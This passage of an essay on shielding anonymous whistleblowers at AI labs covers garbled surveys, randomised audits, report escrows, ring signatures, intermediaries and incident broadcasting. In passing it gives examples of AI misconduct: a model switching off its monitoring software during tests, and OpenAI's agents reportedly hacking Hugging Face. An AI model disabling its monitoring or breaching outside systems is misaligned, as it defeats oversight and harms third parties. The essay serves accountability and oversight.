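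Boudreau and colleagues apply the same idea to surveys and call it "hard garbling". The survey system records every yes as a complaint, along with a random share of the noes. Suppose 10 of 100 workers say that their supervisor has harassed them, and the system changes 20 per cent of the other 90 answers. That adds 18 complaints, for a total of 28. If the supervisor sees a recorded complaint from a particular worker, the probability that the worker really complained is 0.1/0.28, or about 36 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without garbling.

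Head office can still recover the true rate by subtracting the automatic share and rescaling: (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.10. Garbling also means a worker gains less by keeping quiet, because she still has a 20 per cent chance of appearing on the list of complaints if she says no. But the protection weakens as more people speak up. If 30 per cent complained, a recorded complaint would have about a 68 per cent chance of being real.

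Boudreau and colleagues tested the method with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers at two of its plants, outside working hours, and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half of the workers, chosen at random, answered directly. For the rest, the system changed one in five "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewers explained this before asking.

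In the standard direct survey, 9.9 per cent of workers reported threats, 1.5 per cent physical harassment and 1.8 per cent sexual harassment. After correction for the automatic complaints, garbling raised these rates by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points respectively, so reports of both kinds of harassment almost quadrupled. About 9 per cent of workers in the garbled survey got at least one question about the method wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all those workers' answers as "no", the rates still rose by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

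The experiment also tested a more familiar precaution: the interviewers didn't ask some workers about their production team and supervisor. This had no clear effect on reporting. The company had given the researchers the workers' telephone numbers, so leaving out these questions may not have made the workers feel much more anonymous. Still, removing a few identifying details may do less to reassure lab staff than giving them a believable way to deny that they complained.

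A lab could use garbling in its regular staff survey, with a question such as "Do you know of a serious test result that a risk report leaves out?" AIWI runs an anonymous survey of AI insiders in which every question is optional, including which company they work for, and it could garble the more sensitive answers. But garbling makes estimates less accurate for small groups. With 40 evaluators, 10 per cent of whom say yes, the formulas of Boudreau and colleagues imply that the estimate would typically be off by about 7.5 percentage points, compared with about one point for 2,000 staff.

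The lab could reduce the error for 40 evaluators to about 2.4 points by choosing exactly eight of them in advance for automatic complaints. Boudreau and colleagues warn that fixing the number protects people less if the data leak. If Dev knows that exactly one person in a team of five has an automatic complaint, and he sees two, he knows at least one is real.

Written incident reports are much harder to garble. A computer could generate fake ones, but Ada's colleagues would know that the tests they describe never took place. Each fake would waste an investigator's time and might implicate an innocent manager. Even if the fakes were convincing, only three people could have written the true report.

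A lab can instead randomise its investigations, which is closer to the original model. Suppose staff complain about 10 per cent of risk reports, and the compliance team audits all of these and a random 20 per cent of the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, when an auditor arrives, Dev can be only 36 per cent sure that somebody complained. If he suspects Ada, Ben and Chloe equally, each has a 12 per cent chance of being the complainant instead of 33 per cent, because the audit may have been random.

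This works only if every audit looks the same, so the auditor can't go straight to the missing result. A lab that publishes only a few risk reports a year could audit all of them, and then Dev would learn nothing from the audit itself. Auditing them all would take staff time, though some of the audits might find omissions that nobody had reported.

### Waiting for a second report

An escrow holds a report until some condition is met, usually that another person has reported the same problem. Ayres and Unkovic argue in *Information Escrows* that escrows could help people who stay silent because nobody wants to report first. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes Project Callisto, which 13 American universities had adopted for reports of sexual assault. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, although people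 who look for such a website may already be more inclined to report. The average delay before a report fell from 11 months to 4.

Psst's encrypted store for insiders' accounts works the same way, although an insider can send an account straight to Psst's legal team instead of waiting for a match. According to TIME, the matching initially depended on Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer, who wanted to automate it so that even she would see nothing before a match.

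Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a prototype, built with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, that could allow a report to be investigated without exposing its author. The report author's device encrypts the report, splits it into fragments and sends them to several independent servers. When enough matching reports arrive, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who can reassemble and decrypt the text. No single server can read a report or release it early. This addresses a weakness that *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* identifies in systems like Callisto, where everyone has to trust one organisation to resist pressure from powerful people.

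With an escrow, authors don't report alone, but they aren't necessarily more anonymous. Suppose Ada and Chloe both report the missing test result, and the escrow passes both reports to the lab. Dev now knows that two of his three evaluators complained, so the probability that any one of them did is 67 per cent instead of 33. Ben, who wrote nothing, can name both authors. For a single author to stay anonymous, at least three people must know about the incident, including the author. Two authors need at least four, because a colleague who reported nothing must have more than two others to suspect. In general, k authors need at least k + 2.

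The escrow could merge the reports into one account to hide how many there were, but their number is part of what makes them persuasive. Psst avoids some of the danger because a match leads first to legal advice. Ada and Chloe could then decide together whether to go further.

Somebody who is the only witness to a problem may wait forever for a second report. In the garment factories, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that teams with one victim had at least one more in 17 per cent of cases for threats, 14 per cent for physical harassment and 8 per cent for sexual harassment. A rule requiring two victims on the same team would therefore have missed most of the affected teams. These estimates count only victims who were willing to say so in the garbled survey, so the true figures may be higher.

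Several people at an AI lab often know about the same incident, but they may not all report it. Suppose three people know, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting. Without an escrow, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one of them reports. If an escrow holds reports until it has two, the chance that it releases anything is only 22 per cent. People may be more willing to report if they know they won't be alone, but each person's chance of reporting would have to double to 60 per cent to bring the escrow's chance of releasing reports back to about 66 per cent. The loss is smaller when more people know. With ten people at 30 per cent each, the chance of a report getting through is 97 per cent without an escrow and 85 per cent with one.

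A second report may arrive only after the lab has released the model. Psst's early experience suggests that many insiders don't want to wait. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits in a test version of the store, and found at least one match. Gibson said most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

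In the prototype, two reports match if they share a company and an issue, and the Applied Social Media Lab gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue. At an AI lab, that label could match Ada's report with a complaint about an unrelated model. Narrower labels would avoid this, but two people describing the same incident might choose different ones.

A manager who knows the rule can also try to defeat it. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who risk retaliation. In one version, the punishment is severe and a court combines all the accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. Offenders then behave in ways that make a second witness less likely to have something to report when the first one does. Accusations become almost uninformative, and offences are frequent. An escrow that only decides when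 a lawyer reads a report has much milder consequences than a criminal conviction, but it still gives a dishonest manager a reason to make sure no two people see the same problem.

### Proving that the author works at the lab

A journalist or regulator who receives an unsigned report may wonder whether it comes from an insider. A ring signature can show that it does without revealing the author's name. Everyone in a group has a secret key and a matching public key. To sign a message, the author combines their own secret key with the public keys of the others. Anyone can then verify that a member of the group signed it, but the signature doesn't show which one.

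*Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* stresses that the others don't have to agree to this or even know about it. Ada could sign as "one of these 2,000 employees" if their public keys were available. This matches the logicians' model of an unsigned announcement, in which readers know that the author belongs to the group. The model also assumes that the message is true, which no signature can prove.

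Ada has to choose the group carefully. If she includes all 2,000 employees, the signature shows only that she works at the lab. If she includes only herself, Ben and Chloe, it shows that the report comes from someone who saw the result, but a journalist then has only three possible authors to consider. Dev has the same three names in either case, because he recognises the test.

*Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* gives the example of a message that only its author or Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, could have signed. The signature doesn't show which of them signed it, but any reader can guess from the context that it wasn't Snowden.

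The main practical obstacle is that few people have suitable keys. Ring signatures are widely used only in Monero, a cryptocurrency. The same post describes a tool that works with the keys of Nostr, a social network with a few thousand users. Nobody has formally audited the tool's security, and its author doesn't expect many staff from OpenAI or Anthropic to join. Other tools use accounts that employees already have. StealthNote, for instance, lets someone with a Google account from their employer post as an anonymous member of that organisation.

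Trapp describes three similar methods for Psst:

- An employee connects from the office through a popular website, so the company's network doesn't show the true destination. Psst's server recognises the company's internet address.
- A browser extension proves that a site such as LinkedIn has verified the employee's work email address, without passing on the name.
- The employee sends a randomly generated shopping list from a work address to a personal one. The company's mail server automatically signs the email, which proves that it came from a company account.

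The third method leaves a copy of the list in the company's email, where an investigator who knew about the method could search for it, although many people send themselves shopping lists. The second method also works for former employees who verified their address before they left, which increases the number of possible authors.

Proof of membership can also make an escrow more reliable. With basic ring signatures, one person could sign two reports and appear to be two people, which would trigger a match. Linkable ring signatures prevent this by giving each signer a tag that stays the same across messages but doesn't reveal who they are. The tag has the same drawback as an inbox, because readers can combine everything one author has written.

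### Someone to ask the questions

An intermediary can relay messages between the author and the investigator, removing details that the investigator doesn't need. AIWI's Third Opinion does this for insiders who aren't sure whether they have anything to report. The insider submits a question and can discuss it with AIWI's staff on an anonymous call. Together they rewrite the question and choose experts from outside the company, who must agree to keep it confidential. The staff pass on the experts' answers and any further questions.

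In AIWI's example, an employee called Tom notices that his lab doesn't publish its model evaluations and asks whether it should. AIWI's staff help him ask instead how labs in general should decide whether to publish, and what the leading ones have done so far. Someone at almost any lab could ask that, not only someone at a lab that keeps its evaluations private. Third Opinion doesn't ask for the insider's name or employer, only what type of organisation it is.

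AIWI tells insiders to imagine that a "knowledgeable team member" will see their question, and to ask whether that person could tell who sent it. This is the right test, because colleagues like Ben can usually narrow the possible authors to the fewest people. But the staff can't apply it for Ada, since they don't know who came to her meeting. Ada can't always apply it either, just as the evaluator in the three-person case couldn't tell whether the manager would recognise her.

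AIWI also asks insiders to make their questions as specific as they safely can, because vague questions get generic answers. The process can take several weeks, after which Ada might know that experts would consider the omission serious, but nobody would have checked whether it happened. Third Opinion isn't designed to investigate, and it tells insiders to leave out confidential information.

An intermediary that does check facts, such as a lawyer working with Psst, needs to see the evidence. The lawyer could read the test's output and tell a regulator that a named risk report leaves out a serious result, without passing on the file or Ada's wording. If several people came forward, the lawyer could merge their accounts, as a journalist does. The regulator would have to trust the lawyer's judgement at first, and might still want the file before acting. The lab would then learn that the regulator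 was interested in that result, and Dev would have the same three names as before.

Contact with outsiders can itself draw suspicion. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The three dispute this and say they don't believe they dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. One of them had been a point of contact for independent evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) reports that another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch leads AIWI, so the article isn't a neutral account, and none of the three is known to have made an anonymous report. But if a lab treats outside contact as suspicious, staff whose jobs require it will be the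 first suspects when an anonymous report appears. If insiders can reach an intermediary only over Tor, the employer at least has no list of contacts to consult.

### Telling everyone about the incident

The remedies so far are meant to hide the author among the people who already know about the incident. A lab can also make that group larger by telling its staff about incidents.

Suppose the lab announces at a staff meeting that a model switched off its monitoring software during a test. Ågotnes and colleagues note that common knowledge among three people is enough to make a fact like this safe to report.

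Let X be the set of all situations in which some three members of staff have common knowledge of φ. In any of these situations, each of the three knows φ. Each also knows that they have common knowledge of φ, because when something is common knowledge in a group, everyone in the group knows that it is. So each of them knows that the situation belongs to X. X is therefore a fixed point of the definition of safety, and φ is safe in every situation in X.

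The same argument applies to any three people at the meeting, so everyone there can safely tell a regulator or a journalist about the incident, even though everybody knows the author wants to stay anonymous. If all 2,000 employees attended, the number of possible authors rises from three to 2,000.

The lab has to share the news so that people can see that others have received it. The forty employees who each opened an incident file alone couldn't see this, so none of them could safely report it. An email to a visible list of 200 people is much better, although nobody can be sure who has read it. If each recipient independently has a 50 per cent chance of reading it, it is practically certain that at least two of the other 199 have done so. That easily meets the relaxed definition of safety, which requires only 90 per cent confidence.

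This protects only people who report what the lab announced. If Ada adds that the risk report leaves the result out, and the announcement didn't mention this, the list of people who could have written her report shrinks again. Stating the plain fact is safer than quoting the announcement, because the lab could have sent each person a slightly different version. If a journalist asks the lab about the incident on Monday and the lab tells its staff on Tuesday, Dev knows that the source had heard about it before the announcement.

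Sharing information about an incident widely conflicts with the need for security, but the lab can reduce this conflict by telling staff what happened and restricting the technical details. All staff could learn that a model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 50 runs, while only the team that needs the prompts and code sees them. A regulator could then ask the lab for the details instead of relying on an insider.

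If a lab had a rule that all staff receive a short account of every incident within a few days, any of them could report it outside without standing out. A lab that wants to hide an incident from its own staff won't announce it, so the rule would be most useful for incidents that a company discusses internally but is slow to disclose to the public. Turner and colleagues describe several at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

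### A duty to report

Telling more people about an incident doesn't stop readers from suspecting the colleague who complains most. A duty to report can help, because if the lab requires everyone who knows about a serious incident to report it, a report is weaker evidence of its author's character or loyalty.

In the example of the failed content filter, Farah had a weight of 20 and each of her nine colleagues had a weight of 1, which gave a 69 per cent probability that she wrote the report. Suppose a duty to report makes each colleague ten times as likely to report, while Farah would have reported anyway. Her weight stays at 20 but each colleague's rises to 10, so her probability falls to 20/110, or about 18 per cent. If the manager believed that all ten took the duty equally seriously, her probability would be 10 per cent.

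A duty to report can also make it safe to post in situation s of the three-person case. Nobody could safely post there before, because everyone expected the cautious evaluator to keep quiet and so ruled her out as the author. If everyone believes the duty would make her report, a post in s has three possible authors again.

The duty has this effect only if people believe that their colleagues obey it. If everyone ignored it, Farah would still be the obvious suspect. But the duty is hard to enforce when reports are anonymous. To punish people who fail to report, the lab needs a list of who knew about each incident, and the same list would help somebody find a report's author. Staff who reported anonymously could prove it only by showing that they can log in to the report's inbox, which would identify them.

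A lab could keep network records from exposing a reporter by requiring everyone on a safety team to submit a form each month, even if they have nothing to report. The forms would carry no names, and the system would record only who had submitted one. Network records showing that someone used the system on a certain day would then not suggest that they had reported an incident, because all their colleagues use it too. The compliance team would have to read many empty forms, and staff would have to trust the system to keep their names separate from their answers.

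Neither the duty nor the form would help the evaluator. She would have to report the incident, and the manager would see from the access log that nobody else could have reported it.
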